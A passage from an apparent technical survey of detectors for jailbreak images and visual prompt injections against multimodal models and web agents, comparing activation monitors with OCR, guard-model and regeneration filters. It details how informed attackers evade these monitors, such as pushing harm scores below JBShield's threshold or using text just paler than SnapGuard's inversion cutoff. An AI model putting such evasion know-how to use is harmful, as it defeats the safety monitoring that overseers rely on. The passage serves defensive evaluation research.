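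A harder test would include harmless images made the same way as the attacks, such as a FigStep list of steps for baking bread, or an agent's screenshot with an instruction that fits the task. Lee and Choi built harmless counterparts to injections, and false alarms were more common on them. SALLIE's reference set contains 948 harmless examples from a benchmark for web agents, which might help, but we can't tell from the question-answering images in its test.

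SALLIE's test also included only one visual jailbreak, FigStep, so the F1 of 99% doesn't cover optimised images, mirrored text or harmless-looking pictures paired with a harmful prompt.

### What waiting for the language model gains and costs

Waiting for the language model to process the input helps most clearly with jailbreaks whose harm depends on both the image and the prompt. The fairest available comparison is between the CLIP detector JailDAM, given examples of attacks, and MCD, which Hua and colleagues tested on the same data. MCD raised recall from 93.4% to 97.2% and cut false positives from 24.4% to 15.2%. JailDAM received the prompt as well as the image. A monitor with only the image would have less information, but the comparison doesn't show how much worse it would do.

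It also doesn't test the best possible encoder monitor. JailDAM reads CLIP's summary embeddings, but the patch tokens might contain more of the text in a FigStep image, and they could be enough to detect jailbreaks that put the whole request in the picture. Optimised images may also leave traces in the encoder, although the perturbation detectors covered earlier were mostly tested on images meant to change what the model sees, not to prevent a refusal.

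All the monitors that read the last input token can classify the input before the model writes an answer or calls a tool, but the defender has to run hostile inputs through the language model first. RCS adds little computation when the input is harmless, because the protected model would have run anyway. KCD added about 4% to the time LLaVA needs to process an input, and MCD about 5.5%. SALLIE was slower in its fully calibrated form. On Phi-3.5 it took about 2 seconds per image, excluding the vision encoder, with most of that time spent searching for neighbours.

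A more serious drawback of monitoring the language model is that the image has already changed the activations the monitor reads. Jiang and colleagues' delayed refusal signal is one example. An attacker who knows about the monitor could try to change the activations further. The image can also affect an encoder monitor's readings, but the prompt can't.

Monitors inside the language model also depend heavily on which model they protect. Customers of a closed model can't read its activations, though its developer can. JailDAM avoids this problem because it needs only CLIP and the input. Azov and colleagues suggest placing a small open model in front of the closed one and monitoring the small model instead, but they haven't tested this. The small model would have to understand the attack at least as well as the model it protects, and SmolVLM2's results suggest that some small models would not.

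## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from tests with attackers who targeted only the model. Such an attacker has no reason to hide from a detector, so any trace the detector picks up is a by-product of the attack. An attacker who knows about the detector will look for an image that fools the model without leaving that trace.

An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that fools the model but gets a low score from the detector. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives the attacker 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values to adjust, while a typical detector reduces the encoder's response to a single score. Many different images probably fool the model, and some of them may have a low score. Knowing about the detector won't help if every image that fools the model has to leave the trace that the detector measures.

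### Ten detectors that failed

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked ten published methods for detecting adversarial images, taking into account how each one worked, and got past all ten. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Tramèr's team concluded that testers have to design an attack for each defence, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

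A detector may pass an adaptive test only because the attack was weak, and developers who test their own detector have little incentive to find a stronger attack. A good result therefore needs evidence about the attack as well as the detector. The strength of the attack doesn't matter much if the detector fails.

### Response profiles lose much of their accuracy

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested five detectors against attackers who knew about them. One was their own, which compares an image with 70 everyday prompts. The other four were the scores from GeoDetect, which measure how unusual an embedding's position is. All five used the same CLIP vision transformer, and each faced attacks made for it. The table gives AUCs. For comparison, the last row shows their main test of response profiles, in which the attacker ignored the detector.

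| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-10, flow | STL-10, PGD | STL-10, CW | STL-10, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 73.5% | 70.8% | 63.2% | 77.6% | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 74.1% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 74.1% | 68.6% |
| Density | 72.8% | 68.7% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 76.2% | 71.1% |
| LID | 68.4% | 66.8% | 61.7% | 67.0% | 64.8% | 62.7% |
| Response profile | 82.4% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 81.4% | 84.1% |
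| Response profile, attacker ignores it | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 99.5% |

When PGD attackers on CIFAR-10 took the detector into account, the response profile's AUC fell from about 99% to 82.4%. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would mean a recall of about 37% at a 5% false-positive rate. At the same rate, the detector caught 92.85% of PGD attacks that ignored it. A service that relied on the detector would probably miss most of the attacks that took it into account, although Vashagh and Razavi-Far write that it "retains substantial discriminative ability".

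The detector's true performance could be even worse, because the paper says little about the adaptive attack. It gives the budgets and step counts of the ordinary attacks, but says only that the adaptive version "includes detector-aware optimization". It doesn't report how the attack balanced fooling CLIP against evading the detector, whether the researchers tuned that balance, or how many of the resulting images still fooled CLIP.

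This also makes the response profile's lead over the other four detectors hard to interpret. Its average AUC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, about 10 and 9 points above the best geometric score. But the response profile is much more complicated than a neighbour distance, so the same optimisation effort may be less effective against it, even if its signal is no harder to hide.

### GeoDetect's own tests

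In the tests by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, the attacker knew the model, the type of detector, its score and the rule for setting its threshold, but didn't have the batch of clean images that the detector compares each new image with. The researchers tested the neighbour distance and LID on Flickr30k and COCO, two collections of captioned photographs. The next table shows how the AUCs changed when the attacker took the detector into account. The attacks target the image embedding unless otherwise noted.

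| Model and photographs | Neighbour distance | LID |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional, Flickr30k | 99.99% → 67.82% | 98.45% → 83.81% |
| CLIP, convolutional, COCO | 99.97% → 74.47% | 99.54% → 93.14% |
| CLIP, transformer, Flickr30k | 100% → 61.16% | 99.37% → 31.56% |
| CLIP, transformer, COCO | 100% → 68.44% | 99.98% → 83.82% |
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | 99.75% → 51.38% | 94.99% → 71.78% |
| ALBEF, COCO | 98.54% → 71.53% | 91.80% → 89.86% |
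| ALBEF, combined embedding, Flickr30k | 54.84% → 49.82% | 74.26% → 89.83% |
| ALBEF, combined embedding, COCO | 57.02% → 69.88% | 79.85% → 92.31% |

Across all the models and attacks tested, the neighbour distance had an AUC between 49.8% and 74.5% once the attacker knew about it. LID did better, with AUCs between 70.1% and 94.7%, except for the CLIP transformer on Flickr30k, where they were 31.6% and 52.2%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect still reliably separates attacked images from clean ones on all models, but the neighbour distance was sometimes no better than guessing. They also call GeoDetect "robust" to a second, stronger kind of adaptive attack, but they use the same word for the results in this table.

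The good LID results may be partly due to a weak attack. In five of the 20 LID comparisons, the AUC rose when the attacker took the detector into account, in one case from 74.26% to 89.83%. An attacker could have avoided this by using the ordinary attack. Some of these increases may be due to different settings, because the adaptive tests on ALBEF used smaller batches and fewer neighbours than the main tests. On CLIP, the attack targeted an LID score calculated from 20 neighbours, while the detector used 100. The attack also seems to have targeted the LID score rather than the logistic regression that combines scores from several layers to make the decision.

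The two teams roughly agree about the neighbour distance. Its AUC with a CLIP transformer was between 59.7% and 68.4% in GeoDetect's tests and between 63.2% and 77.6% in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's. They disagree about LID, which usually beat the neighbour distance in GeoDetect's tests but was the weakest of the five detectors in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used small images, and their attacks targeted CLIP's classification rather than the embedding directly. Their attacker may also have matched the LID detector more closely, or had access to its reference images. They don't describe the attack well enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

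### One more tested detector, and several untested ones

Wang and colleagues tested Backdoor as Probe, which plants a direction in CLIP that responds to attacks and then repairs the images it flags. Their adaptive attacker tried to make CLIP misclassify an image while keeping the probe's response below the alarm threshold. On ImageNet, with a budget of 1/255 and ten steps, accuracy under attack fell from 39.6% to 27.2%, compared with 0.3% without the defence.

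The three weights tested for the goal of evading the probe left accuracies of 34.0%, 27.2% and 34.7%. The highest weight did less damage than the middle one because the attacker gave up too much of the effort to fool CLIP. Reporting all three results is more informative than reporting one, but a finer search might well find a weight that lowers accuracy further.

Wang and colleagues don't report a detection rate for this test, so the lost accuracy could come from images the probe missed or from failed repairs. The attacker didn't account for the repair and used the smallest budget in the paper. In their tests at 4/255, the attacker didn't try to suppress the probe.

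SAEgis, which counts suspicious sparse features, has not been tested against attacks designed to evade it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, which introduces SAEgis, criticises earlier work for using outdated attacks and fixed datasets, and it tests SAEgis on attacks that weren't used to select its features. But those attacks date from 2025, before SAEgis existed, so nobody could have designed them to evade it.

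SAEgis's count of active features changes in jumps, so it gives gradient-based attacks little guidance. Such an attack could fail for that reason alone, and a tester would need to take care not to mistake the failure for robustness.

The text-reading attention head from Dyslexify has not been tested against adaptive attacks either. The detection rates for VoteAlign, A4D and the padding check come from attacks aimed only at a model, and those for JailDAM, HiddenDetect, RCS and SALLIE come from fixed collections of attacks. None of these rates shows how well the detectors would work against attackers who knew about them.

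### Does an adaptive attack need gradients?

Hufe and colleagues accept that adaptive testing is standard practice but call it "not feasible" for Dyslexify, which stops text-reading heads from affecting CLIP's answer. They reason that typographic attacks are "inherently non-differentiable". There is indeed no gradient from one word to another, since an attacker can't move 1% of the way from "pizza" to "truck". But gradients only make a search faster. Without them, an attacker can still try different words, sizes and positions and keep whatever works.

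Hufe and colleagues used a similar gradient-free method to choose which attention heads to remove. Search also works against much larger models, as *Repeat-After-Me* showed by using it to refine prompt injections.

The test would take little computing time. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 photographs and makes 1,000 versions of each, using every combination of 20 words, 10 positions and 5 sizes. A photograph would count as a failure if any of its versions misled the model. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured for ordinary CLIP on one graphics card, the million images would take about 56 minutes.

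An attacker who can choose among many words and positions would probably cause more failures than Hufe and colleagues found. Even with words placed at random, their smallest protected model classified only 66.84% of the attacked photographs correctly, compared with 75.00% of the clean ones.

Hufe and colleagues also warn that someone could strengthen typographic attacks by crafting images that draw more attention from the text-reading heads. This danger applies to ordinary CLIP models, because Dyslexify disconnects those heads. To evade an alarm that monitors the heads' attention, an attacker would instead want text that misleads the model but attracts little attention from them. The alarm's published AUC comes from tests with randomly placed words, so it doesn't show how often the alarm would miss text designed to evade it.

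### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

The most complete cycle of attack and repair concerns JBShield, a jailbreak detector for language models that read only text. It calculates two scores from the model's activations, one for harmful content (s₁) and one for signs of a jailbreak (s₂), and flags a prompt only if both reach their thresholds:

s₁ ≥ T₁ and s₂ ≥ T₂.

JBShield's developers reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded in their tests on Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that the developers didn't describe those attacks in detail and had not published the code. Derya and Sunar designed their own attack and tried it on the same model with 100 harmful requests.

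An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield flagged almost every prompt. An attack that also took JBShield into account succeeded on 47 of 100 requests, or 53.4% of the 88 for which it produced a candidate prompt. All of its prompts still had a high jailbreak score, but their harm scores had fallen below the threshold, which was enough to prevent an alarm. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples didn't stop the attack, which still succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time.

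Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It uses the refusal direction, which separates the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. At three layers and the last five tokens, RTV calculates the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation, which gives 15 numbers. Its score is

M(x) = min(d₊(x), d₋(x)),

where d₊ and d₋ are the Mahalanobis distances from these 15 numbers to those of ordinary harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones. A jailbreak should resemble neither group. If a prompt is 7 units from the harmless group and 9 from the harmful one, M is 7. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores for ordinary prompts of both kinds, so RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks.

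At a 5% false positive rate, RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had made to evade JBShield. At 1%, it caught 133. They then designed two attacks against RTV itself, and the better one succeeded on 7% of requests while needing 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They argue that the attacker has to push the activations away from the refusal direction to get an answer, but keep them aligned with it to look harmless. If they are right, an attack can't easily avoid leaving the trace that RTV detects.

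The 7% is encouraging but not conclusive. It comes from 100 requests to one model, so the true rate could be between about 3% and 14%. The average attack used 514 of the 600 steps allowed, and a longer one might succeed more often. Derya and Sunar chose the balance between the attacker's two goals by testing five values on 20 prompts. The lowest value worked best, so an even lower one might have worked better.

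RTV also caught fewer ordinary jailbreaks than JBShield. It caught 58% of the prompts from PAIR, a method in which another language model writes fluent jailbreaks, while JBShield caught 77%. For AutoDAN, another generator, RTV caught 72% and JBShield caught 97%. An attacker might therefore get past RTV with an existing method, without knowing about the detector.

The result may not carry over to images, because an attacker who controls an image can adjust it in much finer steps than one who has to choose text from a fixed vocabulary. Derya and Sunar leave attackers with such fine control over a model's input to future work. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that attackers can often reshape a language model's activations to fool probes, sparse autoencoders and outlier detectors while keeping the harmful behaviour.

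### Ensembles, randomness and secrecy

Combining several detectors helps only if the attacker has to evade all of them. JBShield required two scores to agree before it raised an alarm, so an attacker could evade it by lowering either one. VoteAlign has a similar rule, which reduces false alarms but also lets an informed attacker choose which part to fool.

If any one detector can raise the alarm, the attacker has to evade all of them, but the false alarms add up. Three detectors with a false-positive rate of 1% each could together flag up to 3% of clean images. SAEgis instead averages its counts from three places in the model, which greatly improved recall on new attacks. But those attackers weren't trying to evade any of the three, and one change to the image could lower all three counts because they come from the same network.

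Some defences are partly random. GeoDetect compares each image with a random batch of clean ones, and Backdoor as Probe starts its repair from a random perturbation. An attacker who can't predict the random choice can still look for an image that works for most choices, so a test that attacks only one choice will make the defence look stronger than it is. Randomness can also help an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If a detector misses an image one time in ten, and its random choices are independent, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting the image through at least once in ten attempts. A service can prevent this by blocking users after an alarm.

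Secrecy makes an attack harder to prepare, but the details a defender could hide may not matter much. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues hid the reference images from their attacker, and the neighbour distance still lost most of its accuracy. They didn't run the same attack with the reference images known, so their results don't show how much hiding the images helped.

SAEgis plans to publish its sparse autoencoders, so a defender's main secret would be the list of 256 suspicious features. But the lists from its three image collections shared many features, so an attacker who followed the published procedure with other images could probably recover much of the defender's list. Hiding the phrase planted in Backdoor as Probe would help little, because an attacker has to avoid the trigger direction, which is computed from ordinary ImageNet photographs with a published formula.

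Secrecy still helps against attackers who can't study the detector freely, because each failed attempt may alert the defender. But a published detection rate that depends on secrecy would no longer hold once the details leaked.

### What a fair test would report

The most important number is the share of all attempts in which the image both achieves the attacker's goal and passes the detector. If an attacker makes 1,000 images, 800 of them fool the model, and the detector flags 500 of those 800, then the other 300 succeed and the share is 30%. An AUC can't provide this number because it doesn't measure how many of the images still fool the model. Derya and Sunar report the share for RTV, but the adaptive results for GeoDetect and the response profiles are only AUCs.

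An adaptive test must also use the threshold a defender would set in practice, chosen on clean images to give a low false-positive rate. RTV's adaptive test used a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. A busy service would need a lower false-positive rate, which would let more attacks through.

Other details show whether the attack was strong enough:

- The tester should state the perturbation budget, the number of steps and the number of attempts per image, and increase them until the success rate stops rising.
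- The tester should try several balances between fooling the model and evading the detector, as Wang and colleagues did, and extend the range if the best value lies at its edge.
- For each image, the tester should count the best result from any attack, including ordinary ones. Knowing about the detector could then never appear to hurt the attacker, as it did in some of the LID tests.
- An attack with no limit on pixel changes should always succeed. It could replace a photograph of a dog with an ordinary photograph of a cat, which no detector ought to flag. If the detector still catches the unlimited attack, the attack is faulty.

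The tester could measure how much the detector's performance depends on secrecy by comparing results against an attacker who ignores the detector, one who knows the method but not the defender's data, and one who knows everything. For typographic attacks, the number of versions tried per photograph would replace the perturbation budget.

Publishing the attack's code would let other people look for a stronger version. The reported success rate of adaptive attacks against JBShield rose from 0% to 53.4% when an outside team designed the attack.

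## How do feature monitors compare with filtering the input?

An input filter inspects or alters the image, or the text in it, without using the protected model's activations. The simplest filters take milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while the most compute-intensive ones call a second model as large as the one they protect.

Feature monitors and input filters have been compared directly on web pages and on openly harmful pictures. Feature monitors have had their best results on small perturbations, but the main tests of filters against those attacks don't include detectors such as GeoDetect and SAEgis. The closest comparison is by Krakover and colleagues, who found that a wavelet noise filter performed about as well as the CLIP-based detector A4D only on noisy attacks.

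### Reading the text

The obvious filter against written attacks runs optical character recognition (OCR) on the image and passes the words to a classifier. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a lightweight version for agents that work from screenshots.

1. The filter makes a second copy of the screenshot and inverts every pixel brighter than 240 on the scale from 0 to 255. It runs OCR on both copies, because the inversion can bring out pale text on a white page.
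2. It searches the combined text for four kinds of wording: prompts to click, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link and commands that override the agent's task.
3. It also calculates how much the local contrast varies across the screenshot, φ = E[g²] − (E[g])², where g is the strength of the brightness change at a pixel. A value below 4,450 counts as suspicious.

Suppose an attacker writes in grey at pixel value 238 on white at 255, a difference of 17. The inversion turns the white to 0 and leaves the letters at 238, so they stand out clearly. Letters at 245 are also inverted, to 10, so they still differ from the background by only 10. An attacker who knows the cutoff could therefore pick a slightly paler grey, provided the agent can still read it.

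OCR can't catch perturbations, which contain no words. Lee and Choi point out that a classifier that receives only the words can't separate hostile commands from legitimate ones, because the difference depends on the user's request. This filter suits jailbreaks better, since a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whoever sends it. But the attacker can mirror the text, scatter it over several tiles or rewrite it as computer code.

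### Recovering the request and checking it again

A defender can respond by decoding the disguise first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, built such a defence around five guard models, which are classifiers trained to decide whether a request is harmful. Four of them read only text. The defence has three steps:

1. The protected model transcribes the text in the image and describes everything else in one sentence.
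2. It restates the request in plain words, without answering it, and the guard judges the restatement.
3. In the strictest version, the guard also judges the text from before the restatement, and either verdict can block the request.

The four text-only guards blocked none of the image attacks before transcription and 67% to 90% afterwards. The increase in blocked harmless requests depended on the guard. Llama Guard 3's block rate rose by 70 percentage points on attacks and 9 on harmless requests, while WildGuard's rose by 84 on attacks and 69 on harmless requests. The fifth guard, which already reads images, blocked only 17 points more of the attacks after transcription.

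Restating the request made detection worse overall. WildGuard blocked 92% of the image attacks from the raw transcript and about 69% from the decoded version. The decoded version kept 39.6% of the important words in the original request, compared with 79.6% for the transcript.

Zhang and colleagues then let the attacker choose among eleven disguises, five in text and six in images, and counted an attack on a harmful request as successful if any of them worked. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without any guard, attacks succeeded on 89 of 100 harmful requests, and the model refused 25.8% of the harmless ones.

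| Guard | Broken: guard alone | Broken: with restatement | Broken: with recheck | Harmless refused: guard alone | Harmless refused: with restatement | Harmless refused: with recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48.2% | 62.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49.3% | 62.0% | 83.2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65.2% | 59.2% | 84.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29.0% | 33.2% | 35.5% |
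| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 44.3% | 47.2% | 61.8% |

Llama Guard 3 did worse when requests were restated because it had been good at recognising requests disguised as code. It blocked 94% of these in their original form, but 21% after the model rewrote them as prose.

The harmless requests come from a benchmark of prompts that sound dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The attack figures are harder to dismiss. Attacks on the best unaided guard succeeded about 17% of the time on average across the eleven disguises, but an attacker who could pick the most effective disguise for each request succeeded on 66% of requests. The recall figures for jailbreak monitors such as RCS and SALLIE don't account for attackers who choose disguises this way.

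The study doesn't test pixel perturbations or monitors that read hidden states, so it doesn't show how this defence compares with such monitors. The closest comparison is Azov and colleagues' test of SALLIE against two small judge models.

### Guards that look at the picture

An image-safety guard is a multimodal model trained to classify pictures by what they show. In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues compared one such guard, LlavaGuard, with SafeCLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its CLIP CLS token with descriptions of harmful images. This directly compares a filter with a feature monitor, although the images were openly harmful, not disguised attacks. A defence succeeded if the protected LLaVA model did not give a toxic description.

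Averaged over seven categories, SafeCLIP succeeded on 66.8% of the images and LlavaGuard on 49.1%, with false-positive rates of 3.2% and 3.4% respectively. LlavaGuard did better on insulting gestures (73.5% vs. 62.3%) but much worse on alcohol (8.2% vs. 55.5%) and knives (31.0% vs. 65.2%). LlavaGuard's developers trained it for particular categories, so part of the gap may come from differences in what each detector counts as harmful. The result still shows that a small check on encoder features can match a full guard model when the harm is visible in the picture.

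Neither kind of filter is well suited to a jailbreak image that looks like an ordinary photograph. Zhao and colleagues say that these filters often fail against perturbation jailbreaks, but they don't report the filters' detection rates. An attacker can also fool a guard model through its own encoder, as Nie and colleagues did with GPT-5.5 when it was screening images for unsafe content.

### Disturbing the image and comparing the answers

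Several filters rely on optimised attacks being fragile. A small crop or blur should not change the protected model's answer to a clean photograph, but it can disrupt a perturbation that an attacker has tuned to one exact arrangement of pixels.

JailGuard (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes four to eight altered copies of an input and sends each to the model. It measures how far the answers differ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart, and flags the input if the divergence exceeds a threshold. It classified 82.9% of image inputs correctly, at least 12.2 percentage points more than the other detectors tested. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose the alterations and thresholds using the attack types in their own dataset, and they warn that the accuracy may not hold on others. The method can also miss a large, readable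 instruction, because the text will usually survive a blur and the answers will then agree.

MirrorCheck takes a longer route. The filter that Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) describe in *MirrorCheck* asks the protected model for a caption, gives the caption to an image generator, and compares the new picture with the original:

S = cos(z_original, z_generated),

where the two vectors are embeddings from one or more separate image encoders. If a perturbed photograph of a dog gets the caption "a red bus", the generator draws a bus and S is low. For captions by the model BLIP-2, for instance, the average similarity was 0.73 for clean images and 0.50 for images with a transferred attack in one setting. To make evasion harder, the full version picks the generator and encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights.

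A third approach is to clean the image. DiffPure adds random noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. A defender can clean every image without a detector, or compare the model's answers before and after cleaning to flag attacks. Feature squeezing makes the same comparison with a simplified copy of the image.

Fares and colleagues tested all these methods on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy for five of their twelve combinations of model and attack, and includes CIDER, which compares image and text embeddings before and after diffusion cleaning.

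| Model and attack | DiffPure | JailGuard | CIDER | MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, transferred attack | 80% | 81% | 84% | 95% |
| BLIP-2, transferred attack | 80% | 82% | 84% | 94% |
| LLaVA, untargeted attack | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo, untargeted attack | 65% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| MiniGPT-4, transferred attack | 62% | 85% | 85% | 67% |

Feature squeezing was right at most 65% of the time. MirrorCheck's advantage disappeared on the last three models. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity fell only from 0.65 to 0.57, possibly because the attack changed the model's descriptions less. The threshold maximized the gap between recall and the false-positive rate, so these accuracies don't show how well the filter would work if false alarms had to be rare.

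MirrorCheck can only catch attacks that change the caption. A jailbreak image may stop the model from refusing without changing the caption, and a web page with a malicious pop-up may get an accurate caption that mentions the pop-up. Clean screenshots would probably cause false alarms, because no image generator could reproduce a page of small text from a one-sentence caption.

Fares and colleagues also attacked their own filter with full knowledge of it, replacing steps that block gradients with smooth approximations. With seven or more encoders, the filter still classified over 98% of cases correctly. However, they optimised attacks for only ten pairs of images and targets, and even if the filter caught all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as about 31%. They don't say how many of the images still fooled the captioning model. The best CLIP distance scores did worse in adaptive tests,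 but those tests used many more images and different attacks, so the results don't establish that regeneration is more robust.

### Both kinds of detector on web pages

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison, using 2,022 attacked and 948 clean images collected from web agents' tasks. Its feature monitor is a logistic regression on CLIP embeddings. The three filters are JailGuard, GPT-4o prompted to look for attacks, and a LLaVA model fine-tuned to detect them. The table gives recall for each type of attack, with false-positive rates in the last row.

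| Attack | CLIP classifier | JailGuard | Fine-tuned LLaVA | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious posts (WASP) | 0% | 3.6% | 57.1% | 92.9% |
| Pop-ups, emails and messages (VPI) | 14.5% | 8.3% | 11.0% | 93.8% |
| Pop-ups with a fake button | 0% | 8.3% | 57.9% | 75.5% |
| Faint form fields (EIA) | 0% | 5.7% | 30.2% | 77.6% |
| Perturbed product photos | 8.7% | 13.1% | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| Perturbed web pages (WebInject) | 2.2% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
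| Clean images wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o was far better at catching text that a person could see, and it almost never flagged a clean page. It caught almost none of the perturbations. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, probably read screenshots better, but that is little help against pixel changes too small to see.

JailGuard did badly even at detecting perturbations, which it should be good at. In this test, it judged MiniGPT-4's answers, but the WebInject attacks had been optimised against the agent's own model. The attacks may never have fooled MiniGPT-4, in which case JailGuard could not have detected them by altering the image and checking whether the answer changed.

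The CLIP classifier was also at a disadvantage because its training set contained no web pages, only everyday photographs as clean examples and attacks from the JailGuard collection. When Liu and colleagues trained it on one web attack at a time, it often improved on that attack and sometimes on others. Training on the faint form fields helped it detect the posts and pop-ups but raised the false alarm rate on clean screenshots to 10.8%. Training on screenshots with perturbed products raised it to 20.2%. The test is therefore evidence against simple classifiers on CLIP's summary embedding, but it didn't include detectors that read early layers or patch tokens, which did much better on perturbations in other tests.

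GPT-4o caught 75.5% of the fake-button pop-ups from screenshots but only 0.9% from their text, apparently because the attack surrounds the instruction with other text. The faint form fields were easier to detect from text, where GPT-4o caught 91.9% of the written instructions. However, the text version is easy to evade. Its recall fell from 70.2% to 35.7% when the researchers rewrote malicious posts by hand to avoid explicit instructions.

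### SnapGuard on the same benchmark

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on data from the same benchmark. It caught 66% of attacks on average, with 9% false positives, while GPT-4o caught 55% with no false positives. GPT-4o's 55% is higher than its overall recall in WAInjectBench, 38.1%, mainly because Du and colleagues weighted each type of attack equally. SnapGuard's F1 score was 75%, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. SnapGuard's false positive rate reached 14% on clean screenshots, but false positives had little effect on F1 because about 70% of the test images were attacks.

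SnapGuard beat GPT-4o only on the perturbation attacks. It caught 75% of perturbed product photos and 53% of the WebInject pages, while GPT-4o caught 4% and 0%. GPT-4o equalled or beat it on every attack with visible text. Most screenshots in the benchmark have boxes drawn around the clickable elements, but the WebInject ones don't. The boxes add sharp edges, and SnapGuard flags images whose contrast varies little, so their absence may have raised its recall on WebInject. Half of the clean screenshots also lack boxes. If all the false alarms fell on that half, SnapGuard would have flagged 28% of the clean screenshots without boxes, so the missing boxes could explain part of the 53% but probably not all of it.

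In this test, the CLIP classifier caught 44% of attacks with 25% false positives, compared with 2.9% and 0.3% in the other team's results. Both teams describe the same encoder and training sources, so a lower threshold in this test probably explains most of the difference. SnapGuard still had the higher AUC, which measures detection across all thresholds, at 74.2% compared with 65.2% for the CLIP classifier. At a false positive rate of about 10%, SnapGuard caught roughly 60% of attacks and the CLIP classifier roughly 30%.

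### Time per image

Feature monitors are much faster than input filters. Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed several monitors on one A100 graphics card. The other times in the table come from different machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Check | Time per image | One million images, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance on CLIP | 6 ms | 1.7 hours |
| Response profile, one view | 13 ms | 3.6 hours |
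| Response profile, four views | 29 ms | 8.1 hours |
| CLIP classifier in the SnapGuard test | 40 ms | 11 hours |
| SnapGuard | 1.81 s | 21 days |
| JailGuard | 6.12 s | 71 days |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 s | 168 days |
| MirrorCheck | 15 s | 174 days |

The first three times include a pass through the image encoder. If the protected model uses the same encoder, it has to run that pass anyway, so the added time is even smaller. Computing a neighbour distance took only 0.13 ms longer than reading CLIP's confidence. The four-view profile also encodes three altered copies of the image.

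OCR accounts for almost all of SnapGuard's running time, but the filter needs no graphics card. A more powerful OCR model, DeepSeek-OCR, took 79 seconds per screenshot in the same tests. The recover-and-recheck defence uses the protected model instead of a separate reader, which requires 2.2 times the usual number of calls to that model and 1.9 times the running time.

Fares and colleagues say that MirrorCheck can process an image in 1.2 seconds if the generator takes 10 steps instead of 50. That figure equals the 0.2 seconds for captioning plus a fifth of the 5 seconds for generation. It seems to exclude the time for comparing the two pictures, which was about 10 seconds in the full version.

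### Twenty thousand false alarms

Speed matters because hostile images are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are attacks, and its monitor has a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The monitor catches 96 attacks but also flags about 20,000 of the other 999,900 images, so only about one alarm in 209 is real.

A service that blocked every flagged image would turn away 20,000 harmless ones to stop 96 attacks. For agents, false alarms also add up within a task. An agent that looks at 50 screenshots, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one interruption. Liu and colleagues similarly calculate that a combined text detector that wrongly flags 2.48% of text segments would flag about 15.5% of pages with 6.7 segments each.

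The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct. VoteAlign came closest among the perturbation detectors, with 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean photographs, or 0.027%. At VoteAlign's rate, the service would have about 270 false alarms, more than two for every attack.

A fast monitor is better used to decide which images get a slow check. Running GPT-4o on only the 20,000 flagged images would take about 81 hours at 14.5 seconds each, instead of 168 days for all one million. If this second check caught 90% of the attacks that reached it and wrongly flagged 1% of the other images, it would flag 86 attacks and 200 harmless images, so about three in ten alarms would be real.

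This works only if the second check can detect the same kind of attack. If the 96 hits are perturbations, then at the rates in WAInjectBench, GPT-4o would dismiss all but about 42 of the false alarms, but also at least 93 of the 96 attacks. A filter that disturbs or regenerates the image would be a better second check for perturbations, and a guard that knows the user's request would be better for injections. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. Two monitors on the same encoder probably share many of their mistakes, which is a reason to pair a monitor with a filter.

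After an alarm, a service could clean the flagged image and then answer rather than refuse, or an agent could ask the user to confirm its next action. Either response makes a false alarm less disruptive, so a 2% false alarm rate is tolerable.

### Who can install a monitor

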